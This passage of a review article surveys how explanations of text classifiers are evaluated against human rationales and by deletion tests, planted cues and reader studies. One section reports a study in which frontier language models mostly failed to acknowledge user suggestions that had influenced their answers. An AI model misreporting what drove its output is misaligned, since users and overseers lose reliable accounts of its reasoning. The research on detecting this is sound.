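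The method set new records on three tasks, including predicting which content warnings a story needs. But it did worse than ordinary BERT on EURLEX-57K, a dataset of European legal acts, with an F1 of 69.2 compared with 73.1. Because the method selects a window for each of that dataset's more than 4,000 labels, the researchers had to use windows of just 64 tokens. The usual window is about as long as 12 sentences from a film review, so it shows a reader only roughly where the evidence is.

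Newer transformers can also process long documents whole. *Document Structure in Long Document Transformers* (2024) trains one on Evidence Inference to predict the label and select the evidence jointly. This required converting the marked spans into units of the document's structure, and 92% of the spans matched exactly one unit. Unlike a pipeline, the model classifies from the full text, so the selected evidence did not necessarily determine the label.

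### Whether one design now suits every dataset

DeYoung and colleagues concluded that no existing architecture could easily adapt to all seven ERASER datasets, because their texts and rationales differ so much in length. They called for models that adjust the granularity of their rationales to each task.

Models that make hard selections still seem to need the researcher to choose the unit of text before training. The pipelines select sentences, and MIL-BERT selects windows of a fixed size. Paranjape and colleagues also trained a version of their model that selects words, but they too had to choose the unit before training.

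Prompted language models are more flexible because examples in the prompt can show them how much to quote, with no new architecture or training. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) used the same method on five datasets with different granularities. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro two examples for each label and asked for a label and the parts of the document that support it.

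The table shows how well GPT-4's quotes matched the human rationales when its label was correct, and how often each model returned no exact quotes. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which accepts longer texts, for Evidence Inference and HealthFC, a dataset of health claims and medical documents.

| Dataset | Human rationale | Evidence F1, GPT-4 | No valid quote, GPT-4 | No valid quote, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
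| MultiRC | Sentences | 0.71 | 2% | 2% |
| SciFact | Sentences | 0.76 | 0.3% | 0% |
| WikiAttack | Words and phrases | 0.85 | 0% | 4% |
| Evidence Inference | Free spans | 0.62 | 40% | 25% |
| HealthFC | Up to five quotes | 0.37 | 15% | 0.3% |

The models handled both sentences and shorter spans, so datasets with different granularity no longer need different architectures. Long documents were still a problem, and both models often failed to quote from the trial reports in Evidence Inference. GPT-4's score of 0.62 excludes the texts where it failed. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones probably quote long documents more reliably.

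A prompted model reads the whole text, so this would be hard selection only if a second model received just the quotes. Elbakian and Carton tested something similar by giving GPT-4 the human rationale without the rest of the document. Accuracy on Evidence Inference rose from 81% with the full article to 92% with the rationale alone, but accuracy on MultiRC fell from 89% to 83%, perhaps because some of the marked sentences are hard to understand without the text around them.

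## Whether agreement with people shows what the model used

The invented classifier that relied on Victor Hale's name showed that a faithful explanation can score badly against the human rationale and an unfaithful one can score well. That classifier was bad, but a good one can also rely on words that no person would mark.

In *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Wagner and Foster (2023) trained BERT on laptop and restaurant reviews to judge the opinion about one aspect at a time. For example, "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired" is positive about location and negative about service. The human markings cover only the words that express the opinion, which for service are probably "leaves much to be desired". The classifier also needs the word "service" to find the right opinion, so a faithful explanation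 should include it, which lowers the explanation's precision against the human markings.

Explanations from LIME and a gradient method did contain such words. When the explanations selected a fixed share of every sentence, their token F1 against the human markings peaked at about 0.60, with half of each sentence selected. It rose above 0.80 when the human markings determined the share for each sentence, so fixing the share accounted for much of the disagreement.

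Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme case of the opposite failure, in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting predictions with sensible-looking highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They also want tests of faithfulness to ignore the correct labels, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Comparisons with human rationales usually cover only correct predictions, which is another reason not to treat them as tests of faithfulness.

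Agreement with human rationales measures an explanation's plausibility, which is still useful once a separate test has shown that the explanation is faithful. Comparing explanations with human rationales can then pick out, from thousands of reviews, those where the classifier relied on unexpected words. Someone still has to read the highlighted words to tell harmless disagreements, such as one over "service", from harmful ones, such as one over an actor's name.

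The reply therefore depends on having a good test of faithfulness.

### Deleting the explanation from the text

DeYoung and colleagues included two such tests in ERASER. Both change the text and run the same classifier again. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it originally predicted, then:

- comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the explanation)
- sufficiency = p(full text) − p(explanation alone)

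A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it from the text weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, because the explanation alone preserves the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means the explanation is sufficient. Either score can be negative if removing text makes the classifier more confident.

Calculating comprehensiveness and sufficiency doesn't require human markings. Suppose the classifier that relies on Victor Hale's name gives "negative" a probability of 0.95. The probability is 0.93 without "dull" and "fall flat", and 0.55 with only those words. An explanation consisting of those words therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.02, which is too low, and a sufficiency of 0.40, which is too high. If the probability is 0.50 without the actor's name and 0.94 with only the name, the explanation "Victor Hale" has a comprehensiveness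 of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.01, which are both good.

For soft scores, DeYoung and colleagues repeated each test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. The table shows two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Scores from | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
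| Movie Reviews | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Movie Reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Movie Reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On Movie Reviews, attention agreed best with people as measured by AUPRC, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness but barely beat random scores on agreement. On e-SNLI, LIME led on all three measures, so the same method can be both the most plausible and the most faithful. Across all seven datasets, attention had the best AUPRC on five and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six.

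The most extreme result came from Evidence Inference. Attention reached an AUPRC of 0.506, compared with 0.014 for chance, and its comprehensiveness was −0.002. The attention weights picked out the passages that people had marked, but deleting those passages barely changed the prediction. This classifier was poor, with a label F1 of 0.429, so it may not have made much use of any part of the article.

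Deletion tests probably favor LIME, which also works by deleting words and measuring the effect. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the text contributes independently, which is often false. In "A great cast and a great script", for example, either "great" may look unimportant because deleting it leaves the other. Deletion also leaves broken sentences unlike the training data, so the prediction may change because the text is strange rather than because evidence is missing.

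Wagner and Foster avoided the last problem by training new classifiers on the shortened texts. A classifier trained on only the quarter of each sentence that LIME ranked highest was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for full sentences. One trained on the rest of each sentence was right 69.3% of the time, no better than one given none of the review's words. LIME had therefore found nearly all the useful words. But retraining measures how much information the words contain, and the original classifier may have used that information differently.

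### Testing the human rationales themselves

Carton and colleagues tested whether human rationales, the usual standard for explanations, would themselves do well on the deletion tests. They used six datasets: WikiAttack, SST, Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. On each they trained two simple classifiers (logistic regression and a random forest), an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) and RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT).

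The human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, usually the most accurate of the four classifiers, their comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, they preserved RoBERTa's predictions less well than a simple classifier's. Because the same human rationale can score better or worse depending on the classifier, these scores should not be used to compare explanations from different models.

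Annotators sometimes missed evidence, but in other cases their marking was fine. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence says that a man "sits" on a couch and the second says that he is "laying" down. The annotator marked these two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. Removing them changed the classifier's prediction, but the classifier also failed to keep its prediction when it was given only those two words. It evidently relied on them but needed the surrounding text to use them.

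The measures can also mislead when a classifier favors one label. In WikiAttack, annotators marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one ." The classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so the empty rationale appeared to preserve the prediction and scored 0.971 for sufficiency, where 1 is the best possible score.

### Normalizing against an empty text

To correct for this, Carton and colleagues compare each result with the classifier's output for an empty text. In simplified form, their measures are:

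- normalized sufficiency = (p(rationale alone) − p(empty text)) ÷ (p(full text) − p(empty text))
- normalized comprehensiveness = (p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)) ÷ (p(full text) − p(empty text))

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. Higher values are better for both measures, whereas in ERASER lower sufficiency is better, so readers have to check which version of sufficiency a paper reports.

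Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities to the label it predicted:

| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 |
| Rationale alone | 0.80 |
| Text without the rationale | 0.75 |
| Empty text | 0.60 |

The classifier's score is 0.60 with no text and 0.90 with the full text, so the text adds 0.30. The rationale alone raises the score to 0.80, a gain of 0.20, so normalized sufficiency is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67. Removing the rationale from the full text lowers the score to 0.75, a loss of 0.15, so normalized comprehensiveness is 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.50. The rationale contains a fair part of what the classifier uses, and the rest of the text contains some of it too. ERASER's original measures don't account for the 0.60 baseline. Its sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 looks very good (lower is better), while its comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 looks poor (higher is better).

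If the probability for the empty text were 0.10 instead, the ERASER scores would stay the same, but the normalized ones would be 0.88 and 0.19. If the classifier gave the empty text the same probability as the full text, the normalized scores would be undefined because their denominator would be zero.

Normalization removed some apparent differences between labels. The empty rationales for harmless comments in WikiAttack no longer looked sufficient. In FEVER, removing the rationale had seemed to weaken "refutes" more than "supports", but this difference nearly disappeared after normalization. In Movie Reviews and MultiRC, the negative label ("negative" or "false") still had more comprehensive rationales, so a bias towards one label cannot explain that difference.

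RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores of the same human rationales kept changing. Carton and colleagues warn that these changes could determine which of two explanation methods scores higher when the two are close.

### Accuracy with only the rationale

A fall in probability does not always change the predicted label, so Carton and colleagues also measured RoBERTa's accuracy in three conditions. The model was either trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts and tested on only the human rationales, or trained and tested on only the rationales.

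In four of the six datasets, at least one of the conditions with rationales gave higher accuracy than the full text. On MultiRC, a classifier trained on full texts became more accurate when given only the marked sentences, although it assigned lower probabilities to its original predictions. On SST, the rationales preserved these probabilities about as well as on MultiRC, but accuracy fell. A rationale that looks insufficient can therefore improve predictions, perhaps by removing distracting text.

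Training on rationales alone helped most on e-SNLI, but this result needs caution because the position of the markings reveals which pairs are neutral. Wagner and Foster's study has a similar problem. Their classifier reached 90.1% accuracy when it was given only the words people had marked, compared with 84.6% for full sentences, and they conclude that the original classifier did not make full use of the marked words. But the markings also reveal which opinion belongs to the aspect in question, and they are empty when a sentence contains no opinion. When the classifier was given all the marked opinions in a sentence, including those about other aspects, accuracy was 87.5%, so about half the gain disappeared.

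### Curves made by deleting tokens

A rationale that includes the whole text is perfectly sufficient and comprehensive, but useless. To detect unnecessary words, Carton and colleagues removed a random share of each rationale's tokens, from 5% to 100%, and recalculated both normalized measures at each step. The removed tokens go back into the rest of the text, so they still count when the classifier reads the text without the rationale. The shapes of the two curves suggest how the marked words work together:

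| What the rationale contains | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Only necessary words | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Several words that each give the answer | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Many irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Words that work only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

The repeated "great" is an example of the second row. If one "great" is dropped from a rationale that contains both, the other still supports "positive", so sufficiency hardly changes. But the dropped "great" returns to the rest of the text, where it also supports "positive", so comprehensiveness falls. The earlier e-SNLI pair about the stick is an example of the fourth row. "Holds a stick" and "empty-handed" contradict each other, but neither phrase shows a contradiction alone. If one of them returns to the rest of the text, the classifier still cannot compare the two.

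These curves are evidence that rationales are redundant in WikiAttack, SST and Movie Reviews, where sufficiency fell slowly, and more dependent in the other three datasets, where it fell faster. The dependence is clearest in e-SNLI and MultiRC. In FEVER both measures fell fast, which under the researchers' scheme indicates a rationale with few unnecessary words.

Granularity cannot explain the contrast, since e-SNLI's annotators marked words. FEVER and MultiRC also differ from each other, although both have sentence-level rationales of similar length. This is probably because MultiRC's questions require several sentences, while FEVER's claims usually need one. Carton and colleagues add that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotation instructions or the texts.

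### Sufficiency and the unmarked text

Kamp and colleagues doubt that sufficiency shows how informative a rationale is. In November 2025 they published tests of four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on six datasets, including SST, HateXplain and e-SNLI. They used ERASER's formula with the probability of the correct label and renamed the result "contextual impact", because it measures what the unmarked text adds to the rationale. A value near zero means the unmarked text adds almost nothing, and a negative value means the unmarked text makes the model less confident in the correct label.

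In one review from SST, the model was more confident that the sentiment was positive when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the full sentence. Average contextual impact was mostly positive for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT, even though both were given the same human rationales.

Models mostly did better on texts with high contextual impact, although the researchers had expected them to do best on texts with low contextual impact, where the rationale seems to contain all the evidence. The researchers compared the tenth of texts with the highest contextual impact to the tenth with the lowest, using models that had also learned from human rationales. In the task where the rationales had helped BERT most, BERT was right 62 percentage points more often on the high-impact texts. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

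Part of this pattern follows from the formula. In a task with two labels, the probability of the correct label can fall by more than 0.5 only if it was above 0.5 for the full text, so the model was right. It can rise by more than 0.5 only if the model was wrong on the full text. The model's accuracy will therefore differ between texts at the two extremes even if the rationales are equally informative.

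Kamp and colleagues also found no relationship between sufficiency and how easily a model can learn to identify the marked tokens. Their results show that a good average sufficiency score is weak evidence that the human rationales in a dataset are informative. The measure can still be useful for comparing two explanations of the same prediction, since the full text and the model are then the same.

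### Language models that quote their own evidence

When a language model quotes words to support its answer, the quotation is also generated text, and the quoted words may not have influenced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models have no access to the internal process behind their predictions, so their explanations are unlikely to describe it. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

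Brandl and Eberle tested the plausibility and faithfulness of such quotations. Their 2026 version covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. The models quoted evidence after answering, except on the climate claims, where they marked it before answering. The table shows the range of Cohen's kappa between the models' selections and the human rationales.

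| Texts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| News articles: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News articles: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| News articles: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Agreement with people was highest where a few recognizable words indicate the label, and much lower where the evidence is harder to identify. However, the best model's score of 0.24 on the climate claims is better than it seems, because the human annotators agreed with one another at only 0.36.

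Gemma 3 agreed most with people overall but was the worst of the four models at detecting forced labor in the news articles. Its average label F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.64 for Llama 3.1. Only correct answers count towards agreement, so a model that answers correctly only when the evidence is obvious may have an advantage.

### Whether the quoted words affect the answer

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked tokens a few at a time and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct answer. They compared the models' own quotations with the human rationales and with two attribution methods, which give every token a soft score. The first, Gradient × Input, multiplies each token's gradient by its numerical representation. The second, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the output backwards through the network's layers until each token has a share.

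Masking the quoted words weakened the answer at least as much as masking the words people marked, especially for the first tenth of the text. The attribution methods were generally worse at finding the first few important tokens. They often gave the highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, or to details such as the name of a news agency. A model may need an opening marker to process the text, so a high score for it is not necessarily a mistake. But no annotator would select the marker, and it does not help a reader understand why an article indicates forced labor.

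The comparison was not quite equal, however. Quotations and human rationales do not rank their words, so Brandl and Eberle tested which tokens weakened the answer most when masked, and masked those first. The attribution methods used their own rankings. When the researchers masked the quoted words in random order, the early drop was much smaller. The result therefore shows that the quotations contain influential words, but not that most of the quoted words are influential.

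On the news articles, the model's preference for the correct answer sometimes fell sharply and then partly recovered as more words were removed. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing one phrase changes the meaning of the remaining evidence. Deletion tests are based on the assumption that such interactions don't occur.

The models had probably seen SST during training, and Brandl and Eberle cannot rule out that they had also seen the human rationales. This could raise both the models' accuracy and their agreement with people. For the climate claims, the hardest task, Brandl and Eberle measured plausibility but not faithfulness, because there is no established way to apply the attribution methods to a set of separate statements.

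Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that deletion tests work for language models at all. A model may change its answer when a comma is removed, give different answers to the same prompt, or still predict a sentiment after the test removes every word that expresses it. They acknowledge that the last case can also count against the explanation, since the words it quoted were evidently not necessary for the prediction. Repeating each test several times and masking random words for comparison would address some of these problems, but would not help if the model had memorized the answer from its training data.

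### Stronger models and longer quotations

More capable models seem to agree more with people, at least on some tasks. Mihaila compared three models with 30 human-marked examples from CoLA, the dataset of ungrammatical sentences. F1 was 0.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.63 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 for GPT-3.5. On SST-2 the scores were much closer, at 0.69, 0.68 and 0.60.

Better agreement with people does not mean that these models can correctly identify what influenced their answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven frontier models, including GPT-5.5. Each model received a question with a user's suggested answer and was told to state which information it had relied on. It then answered the same question four times without the suggestion. The study counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted the suggested answer but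 gave it at most once without the suggestion.

Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of suggestion was 0.66, the highest of any model, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The experiment concerned suggestions from users, not evidence quoted from a text. A model might be worse at reporting that it followed a user's suggestion than at quoting the sentence that settles a claim. Still, the results make it hard to assume that larger models no longer have this problem.

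Zhou and colleagues also trained four smaller open models on examples labeled by the same removal test, which raised the models' scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. This training aims to improve faithfulness and needs no human annotation, whereas training on human rationales mainly improves plausibility.

Much of the recent work on quotations of a sentence or more studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite their sources. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models can usually cite the right document but are much worse at locating the exact passage. Two methods that improved the choice of evidence also made the cited passages less similar in meaning to the models' statements.

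*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes whether a citation supports a statement (correctness) from whether the model relied on it (faithfulness). A model could write a sentence from memory and then find a passage that agrees with it, in which case the citation would be correct but unfaithful. *ProvenAI* (2026) therefore scores the two properties separately. It compares the cited documents with the expected ones, then removes each document to see whether the answer or the citations change. Separate scores would also suit sentence-level rationales in FEVER, where a model may know from its training that a claim is true.

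Language models are not yet a dependable substitute for people when evaluating rationales. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether extracted passages supported predictions about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, with a kappa mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. These figures are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents.

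### Planting a known cue

All these tests infer indirectly what a model relied on, and Sun notes that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A more direct approach is to train a classifier to rely on a particular word, then check whether an explanation method finds it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a procedure for this:

1. Choose a cue, such as a made-up token "#1" that always means "positive".
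2. Copy some of the real texts, insert the cue at a random position in each copy and change the label to match. Add these copies to the training data.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that contain the cue.
5. Apply each explanation method to the classifier trained on the mixed data.
6. Count how many of the method's highest-ranked tokens belong to the cue.

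The fourth step provides two checks. The first classifier should label almost every text correctly, which shows that it has learned the cue. The second should do no better than chance, which shows that nothing else in the texts gives away the label. In the experiments, classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, and the others were right 50% of the time.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of cue. The simplest was a single token that determined the label. In the second, the token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. These cues are artificial versions of shortcuts that classifiers learn in practice. For example, some sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which no single word indicates the sentiment.

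The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue, for BERT trained on SST-2.

| Method | Single token | Token with another token | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, masked text as the blank input | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

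The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in that one takes the overall size of each token's numbers and the other takes their average. Positive and negative numbers cancel out in an average, which may be why averaging performs so badly. A paper that reports only "gradients" therefore omits a detail that can determine whether the method works.

No method was best for every network. The overall size of the gradient found at least 87% of the cue tokens in all nine BERT experiments, but only about half in most of the LSTM experiments. A method that passes an easy test may also fail a slightly harder one on the same network. With an LSTM, Gradient × Input always found single-token cues, but its score fell to 0.35 for one of the two-token cues in long reviews.

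This ranking also conflicts with the results of deletion tests. LIME did better than gradients in most of ERASER's comparisons and in Wagner and Foster's study, but the best version of the gradient method beat LIME in this ranking. The studies used different versions of the methods, different networks and different tasks, so their results don't establish which method is better in general.

Planted cues can replace human rationales for testing whether a method finds what a classifier relied on. The correct answer is known exactly, so the markings are complete and do not depend on annotators who might disagree. However, planted cues cannot be used to test plausibility, because people would not consider a cue such as "#1" good evidence that a film is worth seeing.

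Tests that use special tokens also cover only one kind of reliance. Classifiers usually rely on evidence that is harder to isolate, and a method that finds "#1" may still fail when a sentence is sarcastic or when the evidence is spread over a paragraph. Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two labels, using BERT and an LSTM, and trained each classifier once. The procedure also requires training a new classifier, so people who can only send prompts to a finished model cannot use it. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with suggested answers is a partial substitute, because it adds information to the prompt and checks whether that information changed the answer.

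When researchers can train the classifier themselves, planted cues and human rationales work well together. They can plant cues in a copy of the training data to find an explanation method that works on their type of network, then apply that method to the ordinary classifier and compare its explanations with human rationales. If the method found nearly every planted cue but its explanations of the ordinary classifier rarely match the human rationales, the mismatch is more likely due to the classifier than to the method. The words the method highlights most often are then the first place to look for a shortcut.

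## Whether words or sentences make steadier and more useful explanations

Researchers can also compare the stability and usefulness of word and sentence explanations without human rationales. An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when nothing relevant has changed, and useful if it helps readers with a task, such as labeling a text correctly. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tested both properties for word and sentence explanations of the same classifiers. They mainly used SHAP, a 2017 method that hides many combinations of a text's parts and calculates how much each part contributes to the prediction.

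### Two ways to score a sentence

SHAP can hide whole sentences. Suppose the first sentence of the Victor Hale review, about the detective, has no effect on the classifier. Suppose also that the probability of "negative" is 0.50 when the other two sentences are hidden, 0.90 when only the second is visible, 0.70 when only the third is visible and 0.95 when both are. Adding the second sentence raises the probability by 0.40 if the third is hidden and by 0.25 if it is visible, so the second sentence's score is the average, 0.325. The third sentence scores 0.125 by the same calculation. The two scores add up to 0.45, the full rise from 0.50 to 0.95.

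The other way to score sentences is to hide single words and then add up the word scores in each sentence. This works for SHAP because its word scores, like those of Integrated Gradients, add up to the change in the classifier's output. It is not valid for methods without this property, such as ordinary gradient scores.

Hiding whole sentences rather than individual words leaves far fewer combinations to try, and the remaining text is more natural. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) removed either one sentence or the same number of random words from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The distance between BERT's representations of the original and altered passages was 8.6 when words were removed and 4.1 when a sentence was removed, so a classifier is more likely to behave normally when a sentence is missing.

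They also tested explanations on a task where the right answer is known. A classifier decides whether a passage answers a question, and the explanation should pick out the sentence with the answer. Removing sentences scored 89 out of 100 for overlap with that sentence, using ten altered copies of each passage. Adding up LIME's word scores reached 38 with ten copies and 58 with 100. Ten copies are hardly enough to score more than 100 words, so LIME's result with 100 copies is the fairer comparison. But the task measures only whether a method finds the right sentence, which is not what a word-level explanation is for.

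The advantage was smaller in a test by Zafar and colleagues, who removed the highest-scoring parts of a text until the prediction changed. For BERT on film reviews, when they removed whole sentences, they had to remove 61% of the text if they had scored each sentence by hiding it, and 68% if they had added up its word scores. When they removed single words, the prediction changed after 15%. Opinion words are often spread over the whole review, so removing them all sentence by sentence also deletes a lot of filler.

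### Stability

Zafar and colleagues used film reviews, medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, and Wikipedia articles with a promotional or neutral tone. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on all three datasets, which gives 12 cases. In each test, they took the top-scoring quarter of the words or sentences from two explanations and measured the overlap as intersection over union (IOU). The tests compared:

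- **Two trained classifiers** that differ only in their random starting point. They make nearly the same predictions, so a stable explanation method should give a high overlap.
- **A trained and an untrained classifier**, where the untrained one has random values in its final layers. The overlap should be low, because an explanation should depend on what the classifier has learned.
- **Repeated runs** of SHAP on the same classifier and text. SHAP tries a random sample of combinations, so the results can vary, but the overlap should be high.

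The table shows the overlap for sentences minus the overlap for words, in percentage points. Each range covers the four classifiers. In the first three result columns, sentences were scored by hiding them.

| Texts | Two trained classifiers (above 0 favors sentences) | Trained and untrained (below 0 favors sentences) | Repeated runs (above 0 favors sentences) | Repeated runs, word scores added up (above 0 favors sentences) |
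|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 to 22 | −17 to 14 | 62 to 67 | −5 to 0 |
| Medical abstracts | 9 to 17 | −17 to 2 | 25 to 65 | −2 to 13 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 | 12 to 36 | −17 to 8 |

With two trained classifiers, sentence explanations agreed more in 8 of the 12 cases. On the Wikipedia articles, word explanations were steadier with all four classifiers. Adding up word scores also favored sentences in 8 cases, but not the same 8 cases.

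For BERT on film reviews, the two classifiers had exactly the same top sentences in 53% of reviews and never had exactly the same top words. This comparison exaggerates how much steadier sentences are. A review has about ten sentences and 232 words, so the top quarter contains two or three sentences, compared with about 58 words, and two lists of 58 words will almost never be identical.

Having few sentences per text also distorts the comparison with an untrained classifier, where sentences did better than words in 10 of 12 cases with SHAP. A medical abstract has about eight sentences, so the top quarter is two. If two explanations each picked two of the eight at random, they would have none in common 54% of the time, and the median overlap would be zero. If they each picked a quarter of the words at random, the median overlap would be about 14%. Because lower overlap is better on this test,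 sentences would seem 14 points better even if every score were meaningless, and their largest advantage on the medical abstracts was only 17 points. The distortion is much smaller for the longer Wikipedia articles. With Integrated Gradients, words did better in 10 of 12 cases.

Sentences had their clearest advantage in repeated runs, where their scores varied less than word scores in all 12 cases. A review with ten sentences has 1,024 combinations to hide, and the researchers let SHAP try about 2,070, so it could cover most of them in every run. This is impossible with 232 words. When the researchers instead added up word scores to get sentence scores, sentences varied more than words in 8 cases and equally in one. The gain in stability therefore comes from hiding larger parts of the text, and grouping unstable word scores into sentences afterwards does not achieve it.

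People's markings vary too. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues compared several readers' highlights in ten French newspaper texts with word scores from equivalent versions of a classifier (*Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, 2026). The readers agreed with each other more than the classifiers' explanations did on the most important words, but less when all words were counted.

### Whether highlights help readers

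Zafar and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label film reviews as positive or negative, or excerpts from Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. They randomly assigned each worker to see no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. The highlights came from explanations of BERT's predictions and covered about 10% of the text, but workers did not see the predictions. Each worker labeled 50 texts.

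| Texts | Highlights | Responses | Accuracy | Average time for 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 750 | 0.87 | 35 minutes |
| Film reviews | Words | 650 | 0.80 | 35 minutes |
| Film reviews | Sentences | 750 | 0.84 | 35 minutes |
| Wikipedia articles | None | 600 | 0.62 | 38 minutes |
| Wikipedia articles | Words | 600 | 0.61 | 52 minutes |
| Wikipedia articles | Sentences | 750 | 0.65 | 34 minutes |

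Accuracy was higher with sentences than with words on both kinds of text, but neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value was 0.03 on the film reviews and 0.10 on the Wikipedia articles, and the researchers had lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.017 because they were comparing three groups. The accuracy results therefore do not support their conclusion that sentences lead to "significantly better human intelligibility".

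The uncertainty is probably greater than these p-values suggest. The tests treat all 2,150 responses on film reviews and 1,950 on Wikipedia articles as independent, but they came from only about 43 and 39 people. A few unusually careful or careless workers could shift a group's average. The 18 extra minutes that workers with word highlights spent on the Wikipedia articles are similarly uncertain, since times varied widely within each group of 12 to 15 people.

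The largest difference in accuracy was on film reviews, where workers who saw word highlights did worse than those who saw none. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only when the task is hard, as with the Wikipedia articles, but the differences among the three groups were not significant there either (p = 0.19).

The design may also have put sentences at a disadvantage. To keep the amount of highlighting equal, the researchers cut off any sentence that went over 10% of the text. In a review of average length, that limit is about 23 words, roughly one sentence, so some workers saw only part of the sentence that mattered.

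Sentence highlights had a clearer benefit in a study without word highlights. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021), in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, gave 200 people film plots with two or three genres predicted by a classifier and asked whether all the genres were correct. Highlighted sentences helped people notice wrong genres. The readers were checking a given label, so the highlights directed them to the evidence they needed.

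### Which sentences people prefer

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* asked crowd workers to compare explanations from two of Zhang and colleagues' sentence-weighting models, one trained with human rationales and one with attention. For each of 166 film reviews that both models had classified correctly, workers saw two copies, each with one model's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or said the two were equal. At least two workers had to agree.

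| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with human rationales or attention | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| Attention or random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

Training on human rationales led the model to pick sentences that people found more convincing. The attention model more often picked sentences about the plot, which reveal little about the reviewer's opinion. In a third of the reviews, the two models' top three sentences did not overlap, although both models had predicted the right label.

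This test measures plausibility by having people judge the selected sentences directly, so a sentence isn't penalized because an annotator marked a different but equally good one. It does not test whether the sentences help anyone decide. In the few reviews that both models misclassified, the model trained on rationales tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, while the attention model picked more that supported the right one. Explanations that justify predictions better could therefore make mistakes harder to notice.

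### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

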